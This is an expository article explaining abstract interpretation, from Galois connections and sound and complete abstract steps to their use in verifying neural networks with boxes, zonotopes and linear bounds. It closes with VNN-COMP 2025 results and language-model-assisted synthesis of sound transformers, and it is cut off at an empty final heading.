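# Abstract interpretation applied to neural network internals: how abstractions are refined, composed and made concrete

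## How abstract interpretation works in program analysis

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory for drawing reliable conclusions about every possible run of a computer program without executing them all. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in France in the 1970s, and *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a unified account of program-analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. An analyser built on the theory replaces the exact values in a program's memory with simpler descriptions, such as "positive" or "between 3 and 5", and computes with these descriptions. The theory specifies when a conclusion about the descriptions also holds for the program.

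Some loss of detail is unavoidable because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts on all inputs. Automatic answers to such questions can only be partial or approximate, as Cousot and Cousot (1992) point out in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks*. These answers are still useful. Engineers in the aircraft, car and nuclear industries use Astrée, an analyser based on the theory, to check safety-critical C and C++ code for runtime errors. Patrick Cousot's introductory essay, *Abstract Interpretation*, reports that Astrée scales to more than ten million lines and lists neural networks among the newer subjects of analysis.

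For both C programs and neural networks, how useful a description is depends on which concrete states it represents, whether it can be refined when it is too coarse, and whether descriptions of single steps can be combined into a description of the whole computation.

### States and descriptions of states

A concrete state consists of the actual values a program holds at one point in its computation. For a program with one integer variable x, a concrete state is a single integer, such as 7. An analyst wants conclusions about all inputs at once, so the theory works with sets of concrete states. If x can hold 3, 5 or 9 when execution reaches a certain line, the set for that line is {3, 5, 9}. An abstract state is a simplified description of such a set, and an abstract domain is the ordered collection of abstract states an analysis may use.

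The oldest example is the rule of signs, which Cousot traces to the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta (c. 598–c. 665). Its modern form has eight abstract states, because each state independently allows or excludes the negative integers, zero and the positive integers, which gives 2³ combinations. Six states are <0, =0, >0, ≤0, ≠0 and ≥0. The seventh, ⊤ ("top"), stands for all integers and so carries no information. The eighth, ⊥ ("bottom"), stands for the empty set and describes a line that execution never reaches.

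Two functions connect abstract states with sets of integers. The concretisation function γ maps an abstract state to the set it stands for, so γ(>0) = {1, 2, 3, …} and γ(⊤) is the set of all integers. The abstraction function α maps a set to the most precise abstract state that describes it. For example, α({1, 42}) is >0, α({−1, 1}) is ≠0, and α({−1, 0, 1}) is ⊤, because that set has negative, zero and positive members. The notation a ⊑ b means that a is at least as precise as b, which holds when γ(a) ⊆ γ(b). Thus >0 ⊑ ≥0 ⊑ ⊤, but ≥0 and ≤0 are not comparable.

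Intervals form a second domain. An abstract state is now either a pair of bounds [l, u], where l may be −∞ and u may be +∞, or ⊥ for the empty set. Here γ([l, u]) contains every integer from l to u, and α maps a set to the smallest interval that contains it. For example, α maps {3, 5, 9} to [3, 9]. This interval also includes 4, 6, 7 and 8, which x never takes, because it records only the smallest and largest values.

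### The Galois connection

What makes α and γ a matching pair is a single condition, which mathematicians call a Galois connection after Évariste Galois. For every set S of concrete states and every abstract state a,

α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a).

The left side compares two descriptions, and the right side compares two sets of numbers. For example, if S = {3, 5, 9} and a = [0, 10], both sides hold because the interval [3, 9] lies inside [0, 10] and each of the three numbers lies between 0 and 10. If a = [4, 10], both sides fail because 3 is less than 4.

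Three facts follow from the connection. First, if a is α(S), the left side holds trivially, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)). This means that abstracting a set and then concretising the result may add states but never drops one. Second, any description a that covers S satisfies α(S) ⊑ a, so α(S) is the most precise description that covers S. For example, four of the eight signs cover {1, 42}, namely >0, ≥0, ≠0 and ⊤, and α({1, 42}) is >0. Third, α preserves order. If S ⊆ T, then S ⊆ T ⊆ γ(α(T)), so, by the connection, α(S) ⊑ α(T).

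Not every domain has such an α. Cousot and Cousot give the example of convex polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and no dents. A sphere has no best description in this domain, because any polyhedron that encloses it can be trimmed to a smaller one that still does. One remedy is to use a coarser domain, such as boxes with faces parallel to the axes, where every bounded set has a smallest enclosing box. Another is to enlarge the domain until best descriptions exist, at the risk of a combinatorial explosion. A third is to accept any description that covers the set, even if it isn't the best. The analysis can still be proved correct in this case, because Cousot and Cousot also develop a version of the theory in which the proof needs only γ.

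### Sound steps and best steps

A program changes its state step by step. Let f be one step, such as "replace x by x²", and let F be the same step applied to a whole set, so that F(S) contains f(s) for every s in S. An abstract step F# is an operation on descriptions that mirrors F. (The literature usually says "abstract transformer", an unlucky name next to the neural network architecture called the transformer.) The step F# is sound if, for every abstract state a,

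F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)).

Running the real step on any state that a represents must give a state that F#(a) represents.

Squaring an interval illustrates the soundness condition. The interval [−2, 3] stands for the six integers from −2 to 3, whose squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9. An abstract step that squares only the two bounds returns [4, 9], which is unsound because it misses 0 and 1. A step that treats x² as a product of two unrelated numbers from [−2, 3] returns [−6, 9], which is sound but includes negative numbers that no square can equal. The smallest interval that covers the true results is [0, 9].

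The third answer comes from a general recipe. Concretise the description, run the real step on every state in the resulting set, and abstract the outcome:

F# = α∘F∘γ.

This composite, applied from right to left, is called the best abstract step. By the Galois connection, F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)) holds exactly when α(F(γ(a))) ⊑ F#(a), so an abstract step is sound exactly when its result is the same as the best step's or coarser. Cousot derives the entire subtraction table for signs this way. The part for the three basic signs is below, with the first number's sign on the left and the second's along the top.

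| first − second | <0 | =0 | >0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| <0 | ⊤ | <0 | <0 |
| =0 | >0 | =0 | <0 |
| >0 | >0 | >0 | ⊤ |

The lower right entry is ⊤ because subtracting one positive number from another can give a negative number (1 − 2), zero (1 − 1) or a positive number (2 − 1). Any sound table for this domain must have ⊤ there.

A sound analysis can prove that an error never occurs, but its warnings don't prove that one does. Suppose a program divides by x. If the analysis arrives at >0 for x, no run divides by zero. If it arrives at ⊤, a run may divide by zero, or the analysis may have been too coarse, in which case its warning is a false alarm. In practice, analysts work out a formula for F# on paper instead of computing the best step from all the states in γ(a), since there may be infinitely many. They sometimes accept a coarser step because it is quicker to compute.

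### Completeness

Even a best step can lose information, because it starts from a description and not from the set that the description replaced. Completeness is the property that nothing more is lost in this way:

α∘F = F#∘α.

The abstract step F# is complete when α(F(S)) = F#(α(S)) for every S, meaning that taking the concrete step and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting first and then taking the abstract step. Cousot and Cousot state this equation, without calling it completeness, as a condition under which the result of the abstract computation is exactly the abstraction of the concrete result. Soundness alone guarantees only that α(F(S)) ⊑ F#(α(S)).

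Whether the equation holds depends on both the step and the domain. Signs are complete for squaring, since the sign of x² depends only on the sign of x, but incomplete for subtracting 1. From S = {5}, the real step leads to {4}, whose sign is >0. The abstract step starts from >0, which includes x = 1, so it returns ≥0. Intervals are complete for subtracting 1, which just shifts both bounds, but incomplete for squaring. The set {−2, 3} has squares 4 and 9, and the smallest interval containing them is [4, 9]. The abstract step starts from [−2, 3], which contains 0, so it returns [0, 9].

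In some applications α classifies single states instead of sets, and the equation becomes α(f(s)) = F#(α(s)) for every state s. For example, let α(s) be "even" or "odd" and let f(s) = 3s + 1. Since f maps even numbers to odd ones and odd numbers to even ones, an abstract step F# that swaps the two labels satisfies the equation. Such a step exists only if states that share a label always have successors that share a label. Subtracting 1 does not meet this condition for the labels negative, zero and positive, because 1 and 5 are both positive, but 1 goes to zero and 5 goes to 4, which is still positive.

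A domain can be complete and still give no information about the value of x. For example, a domain with only ⊥ and ⊤ is complete for every step that always returns a value, because such a step takes a non-empty set to a non-empty set, and ⊤ describes both. A claim of completeness therefore needs to come with a description of which distinctions the domain makes.

### Refinement and families of domains

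Patrick Cousot's lecture slides treat an abstract domain as a collection of permitted sets. The best abstraction of a set is the smallest permitted set that contains it. A smallest one always exists only if every intersection of permitted sets is also permitted. For example, Cousot and Cousot (1992) use a sign domain with five members: ⊥, 0, + (meaning ≥0), − (meaning ≤0) and ⊤. Without 0, the set {0} would have two candidates for its best abstraction, + and −, and neither contains the other.

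One domain refines another if it can describe every set the other can, and more. The eight signs refine the five because they add <0, >0 and ≠0. Intervals also refine the five signs, because + is [0, ∞), − is (−∞, 0] and 0 is [0, 0]. However, intervals do not refine the eight signs, because no interval describes exactly the nonzero integers, and the eight signs do not refine intervals, because no sign describes exactly {3, 4, 5}.

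The domains for one system are thus partially ordered. The domain of ⊥ and ⊤ is at the coarse end, and the domain of all sets of integers, which simplifies nothing, is at the fine end. A coarse domain can be refined in many ways. One is to split the states into more and smaller classes, as the eight signs do with three classes of integers. Another is to allow "or" between existing descriptions, so that "[−2, −1] or [1, 3]" becomes an abstract state. Cousot and Cousot call this disjunctive completion and warn that it can undo the simplification. In their example, the descriptions are the single integers, plus ⊥ and ⊤. Allowing arbitrary "or" between single integers makes every set of integers an abstract state, so the domain no longer simplifies anything.

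For a sequence of steps without loops, each abstracted as precisely as the domain allows, a finer domain never gives a less precise result. Cousot notes that a finer domain need not yield a more precise analysis of programs with loops, because analysers handle loops with widening, an operator that switches to a coarser description so that repeated passes through a loop end. Feed-forward neural networks have no loops, so this problem does not arise.

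Choosing which refinement to use is harder. The ⊤ in the lower right corner of the subtraction table can be refined with Brahmagupta's rule that subtracting a smaller positive number from a larger one leaves a positive number. To use this rule, an analyser has to track which of two numbers is larger, and no refinement of each number's sign separately is as precise. Cousot calls the choice of abstractions completely empirical and thinks attempts to automate refinement during an analysis have not been very successful. Checking against the program's exact behaviour takes too much computation, and checking against another domain doesn't help if that domain can't describe the property in question. The best-known automatic method, counterexample-guided refinement, uses a false alarm to decide which distinction to add.

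### Steps in sequence

The word "composition" covers three different operations in this theory. The first is running one step after another. Suppose that F# is sound for F and G# is sound for G, and that the program performs F and then G. For any abstract state a,

G(F(γ(a))) ⊆ G(γ(F#(a))) ⊆ γ(G#(F#(a))).

The first inclusion holds because F# is sound and because G, applied to a larger set, returns a set at least as large. The second holds because G# is sound at the abstract state F#(a). So G#∘F# is sound for G∘F, and repeating the argument proves soundness for a sequence of any length. The framework is useful in practice because an analyst can prove each kind of step sound once, and those proofs then cover every program made of such steps.

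Precision does not carry over in the same way. Let x be 0 or 1, so that its interval is [0, 1]. A program copies x into y and then computes z = x − y, which is 0 on every run. The interval analysis proceeds as follows.

1. After the copy, the possible pairs (x, y) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best description with one interval per variable is x in [0, 1] and y in [0, 1].
2. That description stands for four pairs. Besides the two real ones it admits (0, 1) and (1, 0).
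3. Subtraction sends (0, 1) to −1 and (1, 0) to 1, so the best interval for z is [−1, 1].

Each abstract step was the best possible, but their composite, α∘G∘γ∘α∘F∘γ, gives [−1, 1], while the best step for the two operations together, α∘G∘F∘γ, gives [0, 0]. The extra γ∘α in the middle causes the loss of precision. In *A proof-theoretic approach to abstract interpretation*, D'Silva, Palmigiano and colleagues (2026) explain that describing variables separately replaces a relation between them with the smallest box that contains it. Here the box keeps all the information about each variable on its own but loses the relation "x equals y".

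The loss of precision compounds with depth. If a program subtracts a copy of z from z, the analysis widens the interval from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2]. Repeating this on the result gives [−4, 4], and after k rounds the interval is [−2ᵏ, 2ᵏ], although the true value is still 0.

Completeness would have prevented this. If G# is complete, then G#∘α = α∘G, so G#∘F# equals α∘G∘F∘γ, the best step for the whole. In the example, subtraction is incomplete because it loses precision whenever its two arguments are related and the description omits the relation. Complete steps also compose into a complete step, since α∘G∘F = G#∘α∘F = G#∘F#∘α.

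The other solution is to use a domain that can describe the relation. Octagons, which Antoine Miné introduced, bound sums and differences of two variables as well as single variables. After the copy, an octagon records that x − y = 0, so the analysis computes the subtraction exactly. Zonotopes, a class of symmetric shapes popular in the analysis of neural networks, also keep track of such linear relations. Both domains require more computation at each step.

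### Abstractions on top of abstractions

The second kind of composition stacks one abstraction on another. Let α₁ map sets of integers to intervals, and let α₂ map intervals to the five signs of Cousot and Cousot. The set {3, 5, 9} becomes [3, 9] under α₁, and [3, 9] becomes + under α₂. In the other direction, γ₂ maps + to the interval [0, ∞), and γ₁ maps that interval to {0, 1, 2, …}. The abstraction for the whole stack is α₂∘α₁. The concretisation is γ₁∘γ₂, in the opposite order, because it starts from signs and passes through intervals to reach sets of integers.

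Stacking two Galois connections gives another Galois connection. For any set S and sign b, the second connection guarantees that α₂(α₁(S)) ⊑ b holds exactly when α₁(S) ⊑ γ₂(b), and the first guarantees that this holds exactly when S ⊆ γ₁(γ₂(b)). Soundness also carries through the stack. If an abstract step on intervals is sound for the program, and a step on signs is sound for the step on intervals, then the step on signs is sound for the program.

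Not every pair of layers can be combined this way. The eight signs cannot be layered on intervals, for example, because γ₂(≠0) would have to be the largest interval that excludes zero. No such interval exists, since (−∞, −1] and [1, ∞) both exclude zero and neither contains the other.

Stacking also shows that "concrete" and "abstract" are relative terms, as Cousot and Cousot stress. Intervals are abstract compared with sets of integers and concrete compared with signs. Even the set of values that x can hold at a given line is an abstraction, since it omits the order in which a run visited its states.

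### Domains side by side

The third kind of composition uses two domains at once to describe the same states. For example, intervals can be paired with a parity domain whose descriptions are ⊥, even, odd and ⊤. A pair of descriptions stands for the integers that satisfy both, so its concretisation is the intersection of their concretisations. If the analysis has established that x lies in [3, 5] and is even, then x must be 4, because parity excludes 3 and 5.

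That conclusion requires both descriptions. The reduced product, a construction the Cousots published in 1979, makes it explicit by intersecting the two concretisations and abstracting the result again in each domain. Here the intersection is {4}, so the pair ([3, 5], even) becomes ([4, 4], even). If the intersection is empty, as for ([3, 3], even), both descriptions become ⊥, which means that execution never reaches the line.

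Reduction can make the next step of the analysis more precise. Suppose the program halves x and rounds down. Without reduction, the interval [3, 5] becomes [1, 2], and "even" becomes ⊤, because half of 4 is even and half of 6 is odd. The resulting pair represents {1, 2}, and no later reduction can remove the 1. With reduction first, [4, 4] becomes [2, 2], which is exact. Domains that run in parallel without exchanging information are therefore sound but less precise than they could be. Cousot describes combining domains as the usual way to refine an analyser, and Astrée combines octagons with dozens of other domains.

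### Layers, activations, features and probes

A feed-forward neural network is a fixed sequence of functions, its layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, or vector, and returns another. A typical layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple function to each entry of the result:

h′ = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. Training adjusts W and b, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary program made of known arithmetic. Each layer returns a vector of numbers called activations, and each position in the vector is a neuron.

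The theory applies directly to neural networks. A layer is a step F, and the vector of activations after it is a concrete state. The set of starting states might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. With one interval per neuron, a description is a box in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to exactly [max(0, l), max(0, u)], so applying it loses no precision.

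Interval analysis can lose precision on the weighted sums, because the copy-and-subtract program is itself a small network. Suppose the first layer has two neurons that both return ReLU(x), and the second layer has one neuron with weights 1 and −1. For real x between 0 and 1, the output is always 0, but interval analysis finds [−1, 1] for the weighted sum and [0, 1] after ReLU. Neurons in a trained network are related in many such ways because they depend on the same inputs, and interval analysis can ignore these relations at each layer of weighted sums.

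Networks are harder to analyze than programs in one respect. Programmers choose variables and give them meanings, so an analyst who cares about division by zero knows which variable to watch. A neuron in a trained network has no assigned meaning and may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations and that a person can name, such as a sentence being in French. They often look for a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted sum of the activations that is large when the property is present and small when it is absent.

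A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from one layer's activations. The simplest kind compares a single weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A probe has the form of an abstraction function because it maps a concrete state to a label. However, researchers measure its accuracy on a sample of inputs, while soundness is a claim about every state in a set. Concretisation is also awkward, because if the label "French" stands for all vectors above the threshold, it covers half of the activation space, and the network may never reach most of that half. An accurate probe at one layer also does not provide an abstract step to the next, since later layers may not use the property it detects.

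## Bounding a network's activations with boxes and zonotopes

The most direct way to apply the theory to a network is to bound how large or small each activation can get, without considering what the neurons mean. AI2, an analyser that Timon Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018, did this for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), which Gagandeep Singh developed with others, added abstract steps designed for ReLU and similar functions. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods and their successors.

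Analysers usually bound a network's activations to prove that the network is robust. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a car, and an analyst wants to prove that it does the same for every image that differs from the photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. Let φ be that set of images and ψ the set of outputs in which "car" has the highest score. The analyser carries a description of φ through the layers and checks whether every output that the final description allows lies in ψ. If so, the property holds for every image in φ. If not, the outputs outside ψ may be ones that no image in φ produces, so the answer is "unknown" unless the analyser finds a counterexample.

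A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Whatever the sign of x, at least one hidden neuron is 0 and the other is |x|. So y = |x|, and the true range of y is [0, 1].

### Boxes

A box gives each neuron its own interval. For a linear layer it is convenient to write the intervals as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r, so that neuron i lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. The layer h ↦ Wh + b then turns the box into one with

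centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The absolute values appear because an input that strays from its centre by up to rᵢ can move output j by up to |Wⱼᵢ|rᵢ in either direction, and in the worst case all the inputs push the same way. The analyser then applies ReLU to both bounds of each interval. The whole analysis costs about as much as running the network twice.

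In the example, x and −x both have the interval [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both get [0, 1], and y gets [0, 2]. But y can't reach 2, because that would need h₁ = h₂ = 1, and x would have to be both 1 and −1. As in the copy-and-subtract program, the boxes don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of such shared dependence. It describes each neuron by an expression

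a₀ + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₖεₖ,

where the a's are fixed numbers and each noise term εᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1. The noise terms are common to all neurons, so two neurons whose expressions contain ε₁ vary together. The concretisation is the set of activation vectors obtained by letting the noise terms range over all their values. Geometrically it is a solid with flat faces that is symmetric about its centre. The interval for a single neuron runs from a₀ − (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) to a₀ + (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|).

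Linear layers lose nothing, because a weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same form. ReLU is also exact when the interval [l, u] of its input lies on one side of zero. If u ≤ 0 the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0 the output equals the input. The difficult case is l < 0 < u, where the graph of ReLU has a bend and no single expression can follow it. DeepZ encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope

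λ = u/(u − l).

Subtracting λz from ReLU(z) leaves 0 at z = 0 and −lu/(u − l) at both ends of the interval. Calling that end value μ, the remainder always lies between 0 and μ, so the rule replaces ReLU(z) with

λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε,

where ε is a new noise term that no other neuron shares.

For the example, x is ε₁, and both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. This gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, so

h₁ = ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂,
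h₂ = −½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₃,
y = ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃.

The ε₁ terms cancel, so y gets the exact interval [0, 1]. This refines the analysis by using a richer domain. Every box is a zonotope in which each neuron has its own noise term, and zonotopes can also describe relations that boxes cannot.

A richer domain does not guarantee a better result at every neuron. Taken alone, the expression for h₁ has the interval [−½, 1], which includes negative numbers that ReLU never returns, while the box for h₁ is exactly [0, 1]. A best abstract step would prevent this, but zonotopes have none for a ReLU whose input interval crosses zero. As Singh and colleagues explain, the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope. For z in [−1, 1], the pairs (z, ReLU(z)) lie in both the DeepZ parallelogram and the rectangle with z in [−1, 1] and output in [0, 1]. These overlap in a quadrilateral with corners (−1, 0), (0,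 0), (1, ½) and (1, 1), which is not centrally symmetric, and no zonotope that covers the graph of ReLU fits inside it. Designers must therefore choose among sound steps, none of which is always the tightest. DeepZ uses the one that minimises the area of the parallelogram.

### Linear bounds and DeepPoly

DeepPoly and a closely related method, CROWN, bound each neuron with two numbers and two linear expressions in the neurons of earlier layers. For a ReLU that crosses zero, the upper expression is the line λz + μ from before. The lower expression is either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. To bound a later neuron, the analyser substitutes these expressions into one another, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. In the example, the upper bounds h₁ ≤ ½x + ½ and h₂ ≤ −½x + ½ add up to y ≤ 1, and the lower bounds h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 add up to y ≥ 0.

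The choice of lower line affects how tight the final bound is. Since 0 and z are both sound, so is αz for any α between 0 and 1. If h₁ ≥ αx and h₂ ≥ −βx, then y ≥ (α − β)x, which for x in [−1, 1] guarantees only y ≥ −|α − β|. Setting α = β gives the exact bound of 0, while α = 1 with β = 0 gives −1. α-CROWN, a later version of the method, optimises these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

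Singh and colleagues compare the domains on a network with two inputs, one in [0, 0.6] and the other in [0.1, 0.7], and two outputs. The task is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. Boxes cannot prove this because their bounds on the outputs, [0.6, 2.3] and [−1.3, 1.6], overlap. Zonotopes and DeepPoly both succeed. Zonotopes give a lower bound of 0.11 on the difference, and DeepPoly gives 0.2, which is the true minimum.

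Boxes can do better than they did in this comparison, where they failed because each output was bounded separately before subtracting. The difference of the two outputs is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, 1.5 − x₅ + 2x₆, where x₅ lies in [0.1, 1.3] and x₆ in [0, 0.5]. Applying the box rule directly to this sum gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2, as good as DeepPoly's. Boxes, which need the least computation, may therefore be enough when an analyst can merge linear steps before abstracting them.

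### Splitting into cases

Another way to refine an analysis is to keep the abstract domain and split the inputs. If x lies in [−1, 0], the box for h₁ is [0, 0] and the box for h₂ is [0, 1], so y gets [0, 1]. If x lies in [0, 1], the boxes for h₁ and h₂ swap, and y again gets [0, 1]. The two cases cover all inputs, so y lies in [0, 1]. Boxes give the exact range here without tracking any relation between the neurons, because one of the two is constant on each half. In program analysis terms, the abstract state is now a disjunction of two boxes.

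The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image produces 2³⁰⁷². Verifiers therefore split only where a heuristic predicts a benefit, and split again only the cases that remain unproved. For networks with many inputs, they usually split on neurons instead. They pick a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive and consider the two cases separately. The output is 0 in the negative case and equals the input in the positive case, so the ReLU is linear in each and needs no approximation. Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, this procedure eventually decides every such robustness question, although n undecided neurons may lead to 2ⁿ cases.

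Splitting on a neuron helps only if the analyser can apply what it learns to other neurons. Suppose an analyser considers the case where the input to h₁ is positive but keeps only one interval per hidden neuron. The interval for h₂ is still [0, 1], so the interval for y is still [0, 2]. To improve this result, the analyser must use the fact that x is positive when it bounds h₂, either by tightening the interval for x or by keeping a linear relation. Leading verifiers keep a linear relation, using linear programming or Lagrange multipliers, which are a standard way to build a constraint into a bound. Combining bounds with case splits is called branch and bound.

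An analyser can also avoid splitting into cases by abstracting several neurons together. The pair (h₁, h₂) can only lie on the two line segments from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The smallest convex region containing these segments satisfies h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which is the missing fact. Singh and colleagues describe such multi-neuron steps as more precise than treating neurons one at a time, but harder to compute. Most analysers treat neurons separately because a graphics processor can then handle them all in parallel.

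### How errors grow with depth

In a chain of linear layers, boxes multiply the radius by |W₁|, then by |W₂|, and so on. The tightest box for the whole chain instead multiplies it by the absolute value of the full product, |⋯W₂W₁|, where positive and negative weights can cancel before the absolute value is taken. ReLU does not widen intervals, but it prevents the analyst from merging the linear layers on either side.

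Box bounds get looser as copies of the example are stacked. Each block computes 2|v| − 1 from its input v, so if the first input ranges over [−1, 1], the true range of every block's output is also [−1, 1]. Boxes give [−1, 3] after one block and [−1, 7] after two, and the width keeps doubling, as it did for repeated subtraction.

Zonotopes give [−1, 1] after every block, because the cancellation in the example repeats. But they lose the dependence of y on x, since the expression for y contains no ε₁. If a later layer computes y − x, whose true range is [0, 2], the zonotope gives ½ − ε₁ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃, whose range is [−1, 2]. Each ReLU whose input range crosses zero adds a noise term, later weights can magnify it, and the wider intervals cause more ReLU inputs to cross zero. This is why much of the work in verification goes into tightening the bounds of intermediate layers.

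How fast the errors grow depends on the network's weights as well as its size. Certified training includes the analyser's bounds in the training loss, which favours weights that give tight bounds. Singh and colleagues note that an analysis may consequently succeed on a large network and fail on a smaller one. Boxes are popular here because they take little compute and are easy to differentiate. Networks trained this way are often less accurate on ordinary inputs.

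### What interval analysis can and cannot express

Certified training raises the theoretical question of whether every function has some network on which boxes are precise. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose box analysis, run on any box in the region, returns bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. Zi Wang, Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) extended the result to many other activation functions under the name interval universal approximation. Both theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them or that they will be of practical size.

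Exact bounds are a different matter, as the running example shows. Rewriting its output as

1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

changes nothing for x in [−1, 1], but it makes boxes exact there. The sum h₁ + h₂ has the interval [0, 2], so 1 − h₁ − h₂ has [−1, 1], ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1]. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], however, the same network gets [0, 0.2] where the true range is [0, 0.1].

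Every other ReLU network that computes |x| also has this problem on some small interval around 0. Take an interval [−e, e] so small that every neuron is linear on each side of 0. The output's true maximum, e, occurs at both ends. The box rule adds up worst cases, so its upper bound is exact only if every neuron feeding the output reaches its relevant bound at both ends, and the same must hold for the neurons that feed those. Traced back through the network, this requirement leads either to the input x, which cannot meet it because it differs at the two ends, or to neurons that are constant near 0. A network cannot compute |x| if only constant neurons contribute to its output.

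Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved a broader limit in 2021. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the universal approximation theorem, where the tolerance is set first and a network is then chosen to meet it. Here the network is set first, so the claim can be chosen to need more precision than interval analysis gives on that network.

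Baader, Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues (2024) found that this limit also applies, in a weaker form, to more precise convex relaxations, including DeepPoly's linear bounds. These relaxations are exact on networks for a larger class of functions of one input. With several inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot be exact for some convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions, whatever network computes them. This remaining imprecision helps explain why the strongest verifiers also split cases.

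### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. The figures here come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which describes the July 2025 edition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh edition for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon. Each problem has a network, a set of inputs, a required property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Seven tools completed the 2025 evaluation, with these results on the 16 benchmarks of the main track.

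| Tool | Main method | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong, strict check | Wrong, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | logical search with abstraction | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 1,872 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
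| nnenum | star sets | 1,596 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,101 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |

Star sets are zonotopes whose noise terms obey additional linear constraints, which make them more precise but require more computation. Each tool was run on 9 to 16 benchmarks, so the counts reflect how many benchmarks a tool was run on as well as how well it performed. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on a combination of branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

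The last two columns show how well the methods' theoretical soundness holds up in software. The organisers checked each claimed counterexample by running the network on it, first strictly and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They allowed the tolerance because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine and fail on another. The tolerant check accepts more counterexamples, so it contradicts more claimed proofs. The theorems behind zonotopes and star sets assume exact real numbers, so they apply to an implementation only if it accounts for rounding. SobolBox gave by far the most wrong answers. Unlike those methods, it samples inputs and reports a property as proved when it finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound.

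The benchmarks also show how large the problems are, although a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool solved it. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, and a time limit of 116 seconds per property. The main track includes image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (weights and constants). An optional track goes up to VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems perturb a single pixel value, and others perturb all 150,528.

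The two image-classifying transformers in the optional track are much smaller than language models, which use the same architecture. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. Their proposers kept them small and replaced one standard component, layer normalisation, to make verification feasible. The language benchmark, safeNLP, uses a language model to turn sentences into vectors, but verifies only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those vectors as input. Its guarantees cover boxes in the 30-dimensional space of sentence vectors.

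### Generating abstract steps automatically

Each new activation function needs an abstract step and a proof that the step is sound, and experts usually write both by hand. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) instead use a large language model to generate the step and a theorem prover to prove it sound.

1. A prompt gives the language model the activation function, the abstract domain, the grammar of a small language for writing abstract steps, and two verified examples.
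2. The model proposes several candidate steps. A checker rejects malformed ones, and a second model tries to repair them.
3. An automated solver either proves a candidate sound for every abstract state or returns a counterexample.
4. If all candidates are unsound, a cost function measures how far each one is from soundness. The best candidate and its counterexamples go into the next prompt.

The language model's mistakes can't make the result unsound, because the method keeps only candidates that pass the solver. Gu and colleagues demonstrate the method on HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. They report that no published DeepPoly step for HardSigmoid was sound on all inputs, and that the synthesised steps match handmade ones for common functions. Since even a step that always returns ⊤ is sound, the method's value depends on how precise its steps are.

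### Probabilities in place of guarantees

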